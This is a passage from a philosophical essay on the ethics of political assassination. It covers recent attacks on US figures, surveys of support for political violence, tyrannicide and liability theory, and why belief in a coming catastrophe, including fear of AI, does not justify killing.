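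Revenge can also fall on people who had nothing to do with the crime. In 1984, Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, sent the army into the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. Two of her Sikh bodyguards shot her dead that October in retaliation. Over the next few days, mobs murdered about 3,000 Sikhs, most of them in Delhi. India kept its constitution and held an election within two months, so it would seem to have coped quite well if judged only by its democratic institutions.

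Governments also take precautions that outlast the danger. After McKinley's death, the Secret Service began to guard American presidents full time, and Congress barred foreign anarchists from entering the country. After Robert Kennedy's murder in 1968, the Secret Service began to protect major presidential candidates too. The burden of these precautions is hard to measure, because part of it is that ordinary people can no longer get near those who govern them.

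We know the motives of particular killers from these histories, but not how many murders would have happened anyway. In 2023, nine months after Abe's death, a man threw a home-made bomb at Japan's serving prime minister. He may have been copying Abe's killer or had the same idea for his own reasons.

### The United States since 2024

Americans have recently had several acts of political violence to react to. In July 2024 a gunman at a rally in Pennsylvania wounded Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, and killed a spectator. That September a Secret Service agent spotted a man hiding with a rifle at the edge of Trump's golf course in Florida, and police arrested the man after he fled. In December a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a street in New York. In June 2025 a man murdered Melissa Hortman, a leading Democrat in the Minnesota legislature,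 and her husband at their home. That September a sniper killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk while he was speaking at a university in Utah.

The latest attack on Trump was at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner on 25 April 2026. Kunzelman's *September 2027 trial date set for man charged* (2026) reports that the authorities accuse Cole Tomas Allen of storming the event with guns and knives and firing a shotgun at a Secret Service officer, whose vest stopped the shot. They say he had sent relatives a message attacking the administration's policies and calling himself a "Friendly Federal Assassin". He has pleaded not guilty to all four charges (KYMA, *Trial date set for alleged White House Correspondents' Dinner shooter*, 2026). Channels TV's *Accused Gunman Charged With Attempting To Assassinate Trump* (2026) counts the attack as the third attempt on Trump's life in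 two years.

If each attack made political murder more acceptable, surveys should show support for it rising. The level of support they measure depends heavily on the question. More in Common's *From Our Archives* notes that estimates commonly range from 8 to 40 per cent, and that support drops sharply when pollsters ask about specific acts.

The largest recent study, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues' *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (2026), surveyed 8,248 people. It defined violence as force strong enough to cause pain or injury, and asked whether it was justified for each of 20 aims. One aim was "to stop police violence", and people who said yes to it may have been thinking of self-defence. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026) instead asked whether "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. Verasight's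 *Views on political violence* (2026), a small poll of 504 adults, asked about physical assault for a cause the respondent agreed with. The Polarization Research Lab, whose results appear in Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, asks about murdering a political opponent.

| What people were asked to endorse | Date | Share endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence for at least one of 20 political aims (Wintemute and colleagues) | May–June 2025 | 35.6% |
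| Patriots may have to use violence (PRRI) | published January 2026 | 20% |
| Assault for a cause they share (Verasight) | May 2026 | 7% |
| Partisan murder (Polarization Research Lab) | after Kirk's death, September 2025 | 1% |

The trend does not suggest that violence has been gaining support. Support for partisan murder was about 3 per cent in the weeks before Kirk's death and fell to 1 per cent afterwards, among Democrats and Republicans alike. PsyPost's *Trump assassination attempt lowered Republican support for violence and boosted party unity* describes a study that found a similar drop among Republicans after the July 2024 shooting, even though they were the ones with a reason to want revenge.

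Wintemute and colleagues did find a small rise, from 32.3 per cent in mid-2024 to 35.6 per cent in mid-2025, but people's willingness to commit violence themselves changed little. The 2025 figure was 52.2 per cent among Republicans who supported Trump's MAGA movement and 32.1 per cent among strong Democrats. This survey preceded Kirk's murder. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reported in September on a newer survey, which found that support had fallen before the midterm elections and that people of all political leanings had become less willing to do physical harm. MAGA supporters were still the most likely to justify violence.

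Some evidence points the other way. Good Authority's *Here’s new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) reports that many Americans will support aggression or even violence against the person they think is doing the country most harm. A general question about murdering opponents may miss this. After Thompson's death, an Emerson College poll found that 17 per cent of voters, and 41 per cent of those under 30, thought the killer's actions acceptable. Thompson ran an insurance company and held no office, but people who blamed him for deaths from refused treatment were reasoning much as the citizen does about the leader.

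Surveys are also a poor guide to how many assassins there will be. Almost everyone who tells a pollster that violence is justified will never hurt anybody, and an attack needs only one person willing to carry it out. Public opinion probably matters more after an attack, when people decide whether to condemn, excuse or copy the killer.

### Why democracies usually recover

A sceptic could take all this as evidence against the cooperation argument, because democracies seem to withstand assassinations. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's summary, removing a democratic head of state has only a limited long-term effect on the political order, and Jones and Olken's result for democratic leaders fits this. Minnesota's House of Representatives was tied at 67 seats each when Hortman died, and three months later her district elected another Democrat, restoring the tie. The correspondents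 held their dinner again in July 2026, and Trump came back to speak.

The sceptic is right about single killings. If the cooperation argument depended on the claim that one murdered leader wrecks a country's ability to cooperate, the evidence would count heavily against it, at least in countries with settled rules of succession. Nobody can honestly tell the citizen that her country will fall apart if she goes ahead. (She can't take much comfort from this, since a system that easily survives the loss of its leader may also go on with his policies.)

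But the argument is about what happens when people generally feel entitled to kill, and democracies may recover from assassinations because their citizens generally don't. The successor takes office by a rule that both parties accept, the police arrest the killer, and the killer's own side condemns him. The dead leader's supporters can then keep dealing with their opponents, because they have reason to see the murder as one person's crime rather than the opposition's new way of doing politics.

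Japan in the 1930s suggests what can happen without that condemnation. Young naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. At their trial they made speeches about saving the nation, and sympathisers sent petitions for mercy with more than 100,000 signatures. None of the officers was sentenced to death, and most were free within a few years. Inukai's was the last cabinet led by a party politician until after the Second World War. In 1936 rebel soldiers killed two more former prime ministers, and the army tightened its hold on government. Economic depression and the army's campaigns in China also helped to destroy party government. Still, politicians who opposed the army now had good reason to fear for their lives, and to expect that much of the public would forgive whoever killed them.

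It would take very few people to put a modern democracy in a similar position. The United States has about 260 million adults. If one in ten million of them decided each year that killing the president was justified, and acted on it, there would be 26 attempts a year. At the historical success rate of one in five, the president's chance of surviving the year would be roughly 0.8²⁶, or 3 in 1,000. In reality, guards would stop far more of the attempts than that, but only by cutting the president off almost completely from the public. No data set includes a democracy that has lived under such conditions for long, so this part of the cooperation argument cannot be tested statistically.

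Jones and Olken's averages also don't rule out rare disasters. Suppose that killing a democratic leader leads to civil war one time in 20, and that we study 20 such killings. The chance that none of them led to civil war is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so finding no civil wars would be weak evidence that the next killing is safe. Disasters of this kind do happen in less settled countries. In April 1994 someone shot down a plane carrying the president of Rwanda. Historians still argue about who fired the missiles, but extremists who had been preparing for mass murder used his death as their signal, and over the next hundred days they and their followers killed at least half a million people. The president was an autocrat, so judging by Jones and Olken's averages, his assassination should have improved the prospects of democracy.

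Lists of assassination attempts are also missing some evidence. The police keep some foiled plots secret, and regimes invent others as an excuse for arrests. The lists also omit any politician who drops a policy because he is afraid of being shot, although he may be the clearest example of an assassin getting his way. If such retreats are common, studies of deaths and near misses underestimate both how well the threat of murder works and how much it harms democratic government.

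## Tyrants, wars and broken norms: when the ban on assassination might lapse

Democracies can accept a ban on assassination partly because voters, courts and newspapers already restrain their leaders. Stalin faced no such restraints. In 1937 and 1938 his police shot nearly 700,000 people, and anyone who objected was likely to be shot too. Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), think it would surely have been permissible to assassinate him in the 1930s. They conclude, in a passage quoted in Montague's *Defending Defensive Targeted Killings* (2022), that assassination is in principle a permissible way to stop human rights abuses. If they are right about Stalin, assassination is not always wrong, though we can't infer from one case how many others resemble it.

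Altman and Wellman also compare assassination with war. Many people think that foreign armies may invade a country to stop its government from massacring its citizens. If a ruler's crimes can justify a war that will kill many people who had no part in them, it is hard to see why they could never justify killing the ruler alone. Tesón (2011), in *The Morality of Targeted Killing*, imagines a dictator, Caligula, who is committing genocide against his own people. A neighbouring democracy could do nothing, invade and win, or send a small team to kill him. An invasion would kill conscripts and civilians on both sides, while the team, if it succeeded, would kill only Caligula. Tesón adds that pacifists who oppose war because it always kills innocent people should welcome this option.

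The comparison assumes that Caligula's death would end the genocide. Leveringhaus (2021), in *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention*, doubts that such killings would always work. In Rwanda in 1994 people killed their neighbours with machetes, and it is hard to see how a leader's death would have stopped them. Even when one man gives the orders, his police survive him and his rivals may fight to replace him. Assassination is an alternative to war only if the crimes depend on the ruler, as many of Stalin's probably did. Within a month of his death from a stroke in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners.

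In *Can Assassination Ever Be the Right Thing to Do?*, Arnet (2022) points out that the argument also does little to persuade anyone who doubts that humanitarian wars are ever right. Arnet thinks assassination is probably worse than armed intervention, because it damages the international order that peaceful dealings between states depend on.

### Why a tyrant is not like a bystander

Janik could save several cities only by killing an innocent bystander, whereas Stalin was himself responsible for the danger to his victims. Philosophers say that someone like Stalin is *liable* to attack, meaning that by being responsible for an unjust threat, he has lost his right not to be attacked.

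A standard example comes from Thomson. Aggressor has told Victim that if he ever gets hold of a tank, he will run Victim down. He now has one and is driving it at Victim across open country, where there is nowhere to hide. Victim has an anti-tank gun and may fire it, even though Aggressor will die. On Thomson's account, other things being equal, a person has no right to life if killing him is the only way to stop him from violating someone else's. A passing stranger with a gun may therefore fire it too.

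Liability matters because it removes the need for a threshold. A moderate deontologist might require a thousand lives to be at stake before Janik may kill the bystander, but Victim may kill Aggressor to save only himself. If the constraint against killing protects only people who still have their right not to be killed, and Aggressor has lost his, Victim doesn't infringe it. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent can also allow Victim to kill Aggressor. So people who defend killing a tyrant can argue that the constraint doesn't apply to him, without having to show that the stakes are high enough to override it.

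Being liable to be killed is different from deserving to die. Suppose a former dictator who committed mass murder now lives in exile, too old and isolated to hurt anyone again. He may deserve severe punishment, but killing him would protect nobody, so he isn't liable to a defensive attack. Tesón similarly says that instead of telling Caligula he deserves death, the killer should tell him that someone will have to suffer harm to end the massacre, and that it is better for him to suffer it than people who did nothing to cause the massacre.

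Most dictators never kill anyone themselves, which makes their liability harder to explain. Montague changes Thomson's example so that Aggressor's tank is out of fuel. A woman called Accessory, who also wants Victim dead, is bringing the only fuel, and a third party can save Victim only by blowing up her truck with her in it. Accessory isn't attacking anybody on her own, but Montague argues that several people can carry out one attack together, just as two people can start a car together when one connects the jump leads and the other turns the key. Each wants the car to start and acts because he believes the other will do his part. A dictator who signs death warrants takes part in an attack in the same way.

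This seems right about dictators, but it could make far too many people liable, because the clerk who types the warrants and the driver who delivers them also play a part. Tesón therefore requires the target to be culpable, and is less willing to allow a killing the further the official is from the crime. He thinks the Allies could permissibly have killed Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, but he is much more doubtful about killing an under-secretary for public parks.

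An assassin may also be mistaken about whether her target is liable. Montague holds that killing someone in defence of others is permissible only if that person would otherwise *in fact* have killed an innocent person. If his attack would have failed anyway, the defender acts wrongly, though she may not deserve blame if she had good reason to expect the attack to succeed. So an assassin has to be right about what the tyrant will do if he lives, and liability doesn't make that easier to predict.

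### Conditions for a just assassination

Eamon Aloyo's article *Just Assassinations* (2013) takes its conditions from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when states may go to war and how their armies may fight. The usual conditions for starting a war, as Leveringhaus lists them, are a just cause, proportionality, necessity, a reasonable chance of success, last resort and the right authority. Tesón adapts this tradition for a liberal government that is considering a killing in peacetime, and proposes four conditions:

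- The killing will save many lives, including innocent ones.
- Its purpose is just.
- The target is morally culpable.
- No non-lethal alternative, such as a threat or a capture, would work.

The second condition is necessary because saving lives isn't enough to justify an assassination. Suppose Hitler had ordered Churchill killed in 1939, hoping that Britain would then compromise and avoid a war. This might have saved many lives, but it would still have been murder, because Germany was the aggressor. The third condition rules out killing Caligula's children, even if grief would make him stop.

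The fourth condition is demanding. A team that can reach Caligula can often arrest him, and when it can, it must, because an arrest leaves open the possibility of a trial. If five of the team would die in the attempt, Tesón is inclined to think that they should accept this risk, as police officers do, because they volunteered for dangerous work to protect the public. He finds the choice much harder if an arrest would kill five civilians.

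None of these conditions settles what risks an assassin may impose on other people. Georg Elser's bomb missed Hitler but killed seven members of the Nazi party and a waitress. Hitler's liability can't justify the waitress's death. Someone who defends Elser has to argue that he hoped to save enough lives to outweigh hers, or that it matters that he didn't aim at her. So a defence of tyrannicide that begins with liability may still need a threshold for harming bystanders.

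### Whether office protects an official

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that elected leaders can be liable too. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he favours the moral parity thesis, on which we have the same right to defend ourselves against government agents as against private people. He rejects the common belief, which he calls the special immunity thesis, that the conditions for deceiving, attacking or killing someone in defence of oneself or others are much stricter when that person is a government agent. His essay *When May We Kill Government Agents?* applies moral parity to police officers, generals, lawmakers and even chief executives, including those in reasonably just democracies.

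The thesis is persuasive when applied to a violent police officer. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When All Else Fails*, a review of Brennan's book of that name, describes a citizen who shoots an officer because nothing else will stop the officer from killing or badly injuring an innocent person. If the attacker had no badge, most people would consider the shooting permissible, and it is hard to see why the badge should make the victim's life less worth defending.

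Under Brennan's parity thesis, the citizen who wants to save the health programme may do to the leader only what she could do to a private person who behaved the same way. Suppose a rich woman pays for a chain of free clinics and decides to stop, knowing that several thousand patients will die. Hardly anyone thinks that a patient's brother may shoot her so that a more generous heir inherits the money. She may be acting very badly, but she is withdrawing help, not attacking anyone. The leader differs from her because the money isn't his and the programme's patients may have a right to treatment from the state, but if they do have that right, they can take him to court.

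The parity thesis is harder to reject when a leader is about to order something that would plainly be murder if a private person did it, such as bombing a village to frighten its neighbours. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Retaliation and Extortion* (2014), an excerpt from a draft of Brennan's essay, raises the objection that citizens might come to *believe* they were free to kill democratic officials. A true principle doesn't become false because people misapply it, but the unilateralist's curse makes such mistakes much more dangerous to officials. Only a few people have to decide whether to shoot a particular mugger, and they can see what he is doing, whereas every adult in the country can form an opinion about a president's decisions.

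### Who would use the permission

Waldron (2011), in *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?*, argues that anyone who proposes a new permission to kill should imagine other people using it. He considers a rule that allows killing named civilians who have committed or are planning terrorist atrocities. Its supporters are probably thinking of someone like Osama bin Laden, but once the rule is law, everyone may use it, and they will disagree about who is a terrorist. Germany claimed in 1939 and 1940 that the Polish politicians it killed had been fomenting terrorism. The claim was a lie, but such a rule would have let Germany present it as a legal argument.

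Waldron doesn't trust friendly governments with the rule either. The British denounced Jomo Kenyatta and Archbishop Makarios as terrorists before they became the leaders of independent Kenya and Cyprus. In 1988 Albie Sachs, a member of the African National Congress, lost an arm and an eye in an assassination attempt. He later became a judge on South Africa's constitutional court. Waldron is sure that if the rule had existed in the 1970s, Britain would have used it to kill Irish republicans who later held elected office. A government that kills the leaders of an insurgency may also be killing the only people who could persuade the insurgents to stop.

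Leveringhaus objects that people abuse every permission to use force. They lie about self-defence, and so do states when they start wars, but we don't conclude that self-defence is wrong. Leveringhaus thinks critics must show that governments would abuse assassination *more* than the uses of force we already accept, which is an empirical matter.

Waldron answers that we allow self-defence only because we check it. If you kill someone and say that he attacked you, the police investigate, and if they doubt your story a court decides. Governments do everything they can to prevent such investigations of their own secret killings, sometimes for good reasons, such as the need to protect informants. When officials have several days to act, they could review the evidence beforehand, and Waldron believes that Israel's army has sometimes done so. But he wants a review that could stop an unjustified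 killing and lead to prosecutions, and he sees little sign that governments would accept one.

To guard against abuse, Altman and Wellman propose that an international body should authorise assassinations after the accused ruler has had a chance to reply. They leave open whether even this system would be permissible. Leveringhaus objects that a ruler who knew about the proceedings would stop travelling, strengthen his bunker and round up anyone he suspected of helping his enemies. If so, publicity would make an assassination accountable but also likely to fail.

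These are strong reasons against legalizing assassination, but they don't show that killing Stalin would have been wrong. Tesón likewise thinks that a targeted killing can be morally permissible, but that liberal democracies should prohibit the practice by law.

Waldron's deeper worry also applies to private moral reasoning. He thinks the rule against murder survives great temptation only because people treat it as a taboo. The laws of war let soldiers kill only other soldiers because this was the one limit armies had shown they could keep, not because anyone had found a good reason why soldiers should die. It is therefore reckless to look for reasons behind that permission and extend them to new victims, as Altman and Wellman's comparison with war does. Waldron's warning is sensible, particularly for officials looking for an excuse. But someone living under Stalin in 1937 wouldn't need an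 analogy with soldiers to see that killing him could save innocent people.

### Necessity and the appeal of pacifism

Most defenders of assassination agree that it is justified only when it is necessary. If voters, judges or legislators can remove a leader, killing him isn't necessary, however much harm he does in the meantime. Unlike assassination, lawful removal is also something the losing side can accept. The leader's supporters can see that he lost a vote or a trial, and they can try to win the next vote.

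Tadros (2026), in *On Pacifism*, defends a general condition of this kind, that nobody may use violence if there is another way to achieve the same end. He calls people who take it seriously "necessitists". They look hard and imaginatively for peaceful solutions and are suspicious of anyone who says there aren't any.

Tadros thinks pacifism is clearly false. If you could save millions of people by harming the man who is about to kill them, you would at least be permitted to do it. Some pacifists, including Martin Luther King, have held the weaker view that violence is wrong in the world as it is. But Tadros doubts anyone can know enough about the future to be sure of this, since violence might one day be the only way to stop terrorists from getting a nuclear weapon, or to protect people from a brutal government.

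Even so, he thinks preaching pacifism may often have been the best thing to do. Gandhi and King would probably have achieved less by preaching that "violence is rarely the answer", which inspires nobody. If people are too fond of violence, and the only alternative is to leave them that way, it is better to make them pacifists.

Tadros's view resembles the cooperation argument, since both support a firmer rule than someone with perfect judgment would need. But Tadros treats the slogan only as a useful exaggeration, while defenders of the cooperation argument claim that the citizen would act *wrongly* by killing the leader.

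### When other people have broken the rule

The possible exceptions so far depend on what the target has done, but someone might also claim one because other people are already killing for political ends. If the rule against assassination protects us only because people generally keep it, perhaps it stops binding us when they don't. Scott Alexander works through this problem in *What Deontological Bars?* by trying a series of tests to determine which norms bind us.

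He begins with the familiar idea that you should act only as you would want everyone to act. This rules out assassination, but it seems to imply that Ukraine should abolish its army. If every country did this, war would end and governments could spend their military budgets on something better, but if Ukraine did it alone, Russia would conquer it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, by this test you should cooperate because each player gets 3 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect, even when you know the other player will defect and leave you with 0.

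Thing of Things' *Quaker Peace Testimony* discusses colonial Pennsylvania, one of the communities that have appeared to succeed without an army. Its pacifist Quaker government fought no wars, but it could rely on British soldiers to fight for it when necessary.

One could defend the test by describing Ukraine's policy more carefully, as keeping an army while hostile neighbours keep theirs, which everyone could safely do. But if people may describe their policies as they like, the citizen can describe hers as killing a leader only when this will really save thousands of lives. To rule this out, we have to judge a policy as Hooker judges moral codes, by what happens when real people adopt it.

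Alexander's second test is that you should not be the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine passes because other countries already have armies, but an assassin in a peaceful democracy fails because most people there follow the rule against assassination and the police arrest those who don't. But if one party constantly murdered the other's leaders, Alexander thinks the victims' party might have the right to retaliate.

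But people eager to abandon a norm will find signs everywhere that it has stopped functioning. Alexander doesn't think the recent attempts on President Trump's life entitle Republicans to murder anyone in return, and he says even a successful assassination wouldn't, but he expects some paranoid person to disagree. He admits he has no formula to stop this and suggests we may have to rely on common sense.

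Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that some lone fanatic murders a prominent politician, and that the victim's party treats this as the other party's defection and retaliates forever, as in grim trigger. Peace between the two parties will then last ten years on average, with a chance of about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰) that it lasts twenty, even if neither party ever orders a murder. A norm that lapsed at the first violation would therefore be nearly useless in a large country.

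The second test also permits things that seem wrong. Alexander asks whether he could exaggerate the merits of an excellent charity on his blog so that readers would give it more money. There is no functioning norm against mild misinformation online, so he wouldn't be the first to defect, but he still thinks he shouldn't.

His final version is therefore that you should not do anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that you would be cooperating while your enemy defected. Ukraine may keep its army under this rule, since disarming would leave it at the mercy of an armed enemy. But Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' lies aren't aimed at him and don't guarantee that he will lose.

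But perhaps they make him lose a little. If he loses 10 per cent of his subscribers to dishonest rivals, he thinks he should put up with it. He doesn't know what percentage would be too much, or whether he believes misleading people would become permissible at that point. Moderate deontologists have the same difficulty saying how many lives must be at stake to justify a killing. An exception for people whose enemies have defected also needs a threshold, which is no easier to find.

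In the last case, you could become a guard in a concentration camp, and you expect to get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be slightly better off if you took the job. The norm against working there has already collapsed, and you wouldn't be taking advantage of anyone who was holding back. Alexander points out that a rule against breaking *unbroken* norms would let you accept. To refuse, he thinks, you would have to commit to acting as if everyone would follow your rule, and then it is hard to explain why Ukraine may keep its army.

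We can resolve this by asking who has a claim on your restraint. By keeping its army, Ukraine refuses to trust a neighbour that has given it no reason for trust, and the neighbour can't complain because it is armed too. A prisoner beaten by a guard does have a complaint, however many other guards are beating people. When one rival breaks a norm between them, the norm can stop protecting that rival, but it still protects third parties who did nothing.

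Retaliation after an assassination is wrong for the same reason. If a fanatic murders a Republican leader, a Democratic senator who had nothing to do with it still has all her rights. Even in Alexander's imaginary country, where one party constantly murders the other's leaders, the victims' party could claim a right to attack only the people who organised the murders, and only if the police and the courts wouldn't act. Those people are possible targets because of their liability, and the breakdown of the norm matters mainly as evidence that nothing milder would work.

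### A president, a dictator and an admiral

The cooperation argument and moderate deontology often give the same verdict for different reasons. In April 1943, American naval intelligence intercepted the itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's combined fleet, and fighter planes shot him down four days later. The table compares his killing with the killing of an elected leader and of a dictator.

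| Target | Cooperation argument | Moderate deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Elected leader with a deadly but lawful policy | Forbidden, because opponents must be safe from one another's estimates | Forbidden, because he isn't liable and the stakes are below the threshold |
| Dictator during a mass killing | Permissible if the crimes are plain to everyone and nothing else will stop them | Permissible if necessary, because he is liable |
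| Enemy commander in war | Permissible to either side, within rules that both can keep | Permissible to the side with a just cause |

The two views agree most about the dictator. Moderates say he has lost his right not to be attacked. Defenders of the cooperation argument say his subjects already have no safety from him, so a rule that spares him protects very little. And because anyone can see the massacres, allowing people to kill him doesn't allow every angry voter to kill a president.

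Foreign governments have more to lose from assassinating a tyrant than his subjects do. They have to negotiate with many rulers they consider criminals, and a ruler who expects an assassin may refuse to negotiate. Waldron recalls Immanuel Kant's rule that a state at war must not use assassins, poisoners or any other means that would make mutual trust impossible in a future peace. When the American senator Lindsey Graham called in March 2022 for the assassination of the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, politicians of both parties criticised him. Arnet takes the reaction as a sign that even talk of assassination damages serious diplomacy.

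The two views differ more about enemy commanders. Yamamoto was fighting for an aggressor, so a moderate can say that he was liable to be killed. But if Japanese pilots had shot down his American counterpart, many moderates would have to call it wrong, because the American was resisting aggression and had done nothing to lose his rights. A defender of the cooperation argument has good reason to let both sides kill each other's commanders. Each side thinks its own cause is just, so a rule that favoured the just side would restrain neither. Waldron wants to keep the line between soldiers and civilians for the same reason. Every democracy puts a civilian in charge of its armed forces, so a rule that permitted killing the civilians who direct an unjust war would be used against Churchill as readily as against a dictator.

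Some limits on killing soldiers may be purely conventional. Tesón imagines an enemy colonel on holiday, far from the fighting. If both armies have agreed to spare officers on leave, and the enemy keeps the agreement, it would be wrong to shoot him even if he were culpable and his death would save lives. The philosopher Daniel Statman thinks the colonel's location matters only because of such agreements. If Statman is right, the colonel loses this protection when his own army starts shooting officers on leave. Tesón calls it a close call but disagrees, because the colonel may not be culpable and has temporarily stopped taking part in the war. Either way, nothing the colonel's army does could make it permissible to shoot his daughter.

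The two views agree about elected leaders in every ordinary case. They disagree when only one person knows that a million lives are at stake, and when a leader is becoming a tyrant. Suppose an aide discovers that the president has secretly arranged to cancel the next election and have his opponents shot. She has no documents, and the officials she might tell are part of the plan. A moderate could say that the president is already liable, and that she may kill him if nothing else would save his opponents. Under the cooperation argument, she may not kill him, because nobody else could distinguish her from a deluded person with the same story. She would have to accuse him publicly, at great risk to herself, and otherwise wait until he acted openly. By then he would have the army's support, and some of his opponents might already be dead.

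## Why believing that a catastrophe is coming does not license killing

The aide who discovers the president's plan is alone with what she knows, but many people openly hold comparable beliefs. They think certain people's lawful work is killing the innocent on a huge scale, or soon will. Their opponents often reply that if they really believed this, they would think violence justified, so either they secretly approve of it or they don't believe what they say.

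This challenge rests on a respectable argument. If anyone may use deadly force to defend innocent people when nothing milder will work, and you believe that a man is about to cause thousands of deaths, the permission seems to cover killing him. If you deny this, you must apparently either reject the permission or not mean what you said about the man.

### A challenge that fits rival beliefs

In March 1993 an opponent of abortion murdered David Gunn, a doctor who performed abortions in Pensacola, Florida. In July 1994 Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, shot dead another Pensacola doctor, John Britton, and his bodyguard, James Barrett. Hill argued that we may defend an unborn child with any force we may use to defend a born one. The magazine First Things put this argument to well-known opponents of abortion, and *Killing Abortionists* (Alvare, Arkes and colleagues) collects their responses.

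Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* pointed out that Operation Rescue, a group that protested at clinics, was not pacifist and had already denied that democratic laws should stand in its way. The essay concluded that "Paul Hill understands their logic better than they do." The National Right to Life Committee, however, had condemned Hill's decision unequivocally while mourning the deaths of "unborn children". First Things' *Baby Talk* (1995) drew the opposite conclusion from Time's, taking such reactions as a sign that people in the anti-abortion movement often say things they don't and shouldn't mean.

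People who fear artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same challenge, since many of them believe that companies are on course to build machines far more intelligent than humans, which would probably kill everyone. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects examples of the replies they receive. One critic told them to have the courage of their convictions or be quiet. Another said they had to decide whether attacking the head of an AI company was "completely insane" or "totally sensible". Mowshowitz regards this as a trap, because critics can say they are dangerous and must be stopped if they endorse violence, and can ignore them if they don't.

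He also reports that some people who want AI to advance faster have threatened those who oppose this, reasoning that AI will cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. If sincerely believing that a catastrophe is coming were enough to permit killing, it would permit Hill to kill, as well as a person who attacks AI developers and a person who attacks the campaigners trying to stop those developers. The last two would each be entitled to kill the other, much like the two citizens who each think the other side's leader will cause thousands of deaths.

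On 10 April 2026 someone set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was injured (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*). The authorities accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas, whose writings, they say, warned of "impending extinction". In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026), and he also faces federal charges. After a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

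If the lawyer is right, we can learn little from the attack about what fear of AI would lead a clear-thinking person to do. The attack still revived the challenge, and some people used it to argue that nobody should say AI might kill everyone. That conclusion is much too strong because, as Chappell argued about utilitarianism, the danger of believing something is not evidence that it is false.

### Whether violence would help

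Yudkowsky responded to the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He expects superhuman machines to kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building them, but denies that private violence could prevent this. Many companies in many countries are trying to build such machines. Yudkowsky thinks that if the head of one laboratory tried to close it, the owners would replace him, and if a researcher died, somebody else would make a similar discovery a few months later. In his view, stopping 5 per cent of the research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5 per cent of humanity.

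He compares the challenge to asking how certain you must be that your child has terminal cancer before you start killing puppies. It doesn't matter how certain you are, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One reader objected that an attacker wouldn't accept this comparison, since he thinks he is removing one of the causes of the danger, and suggested a parent who kills smokers to keep her daughter's cancer from coming back. This comparison is better because smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers still wouldn't help her daughter.

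We can put the point more exactly. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if you do nothing and *p*′ the chance if you kill someone. With *N* lives at stake, the number you can expect to save is

(*p* − *p*′)*N*.

A person who is convinced that catastrophe is coming thinks *p* is close to 1. She can't infer *p*′ from this, and it may be just as high or higher. The challenge goes from a high *p* to a case for violence without showing that *p*′ is lower.

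Even so, "it almost certainly won't work" is a weaker reply than it sounds. If *N* is 8 billion, a killing that lowered the risk by only one in a million could be expected to save 8,000 lives. To oppose the killing, a consequentialist who accepts that figure needs some reason to think that violence is at least as likely to *increase* the danger. Suppose the killing has a one in 10,000 chance of averting the catastrophe and a one in 1,000 chance of wrecking an agreement that would have averted it. On balance, the killing can then be expected to cause 7.2 million deaths, and more if more lives are at stake.

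Yudkowsky does think violence increases the danger from AI. He says it scares and offends people whose support the campaign needs, and he sees evidence of this in how some of the campaign's enemies taunt people for fearing AI without resorting to violence. If these enemies expected violence to slow AI down, they would be afraid of it instead of encouraging it.

He also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially where the police function. His readers disputed how much these prove. One pointed out that the American revolutionaries took up arms and won, and that successful violent movements can later hide or justify what they did. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work but gave only a 40 per cent chance that they backfire. A critic of his review replied that hardly anyone would want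 to publish a paper showing that violence works. Unfortunately, when the stakes are enormous, the case against violence depends on its backfiring, which is the less certain of the two findings.

The reply also works less well for some causes than for others. Yudkowsky himself notes that someone who opposes abortion and gets it banned in one state may prevent a thousand abortions a year, and would see that as a solid achievement. By the same reasoning, an opponent of abortion can't rule out a killing merely because it wouldn't prevent most abortions. *Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* (2015) presses this point with a case in which Batman finds people killing six-year-olds. The essay treats the objection that killing the attackers probably won't save any lives as only a reminder that defensive killing must be necessary.

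Opponents of abortion can still reply that patients would go to other doctors, and that the killings damaged their cause. Christianity Today reported in 1994 that Britton's murder had further undermined 20 years of nonviolent protest. This may well be true, but it would be odd for that to be their main objection to shooting him.

### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky wants a treaty that keeps specialised AI chips in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have other countries destroy it with conventional weapons. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz concludes that Yudkowsky's only possible objection to smaller acts of violence is that they don't work as well.

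Yudkowsky answers that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict it and avoid it. If you pay your taxes, nobody will arrest you for not paying them. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest has good reason to complain that the law is unjust, but he can at least learn what he must do to be left alone. When a state works well, force comes from only a few sources, and ordinary people can learn their rules. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would forbid everyone, including Altman, to build a superhuman machine, and Altman would have nothing to fear if he complied.

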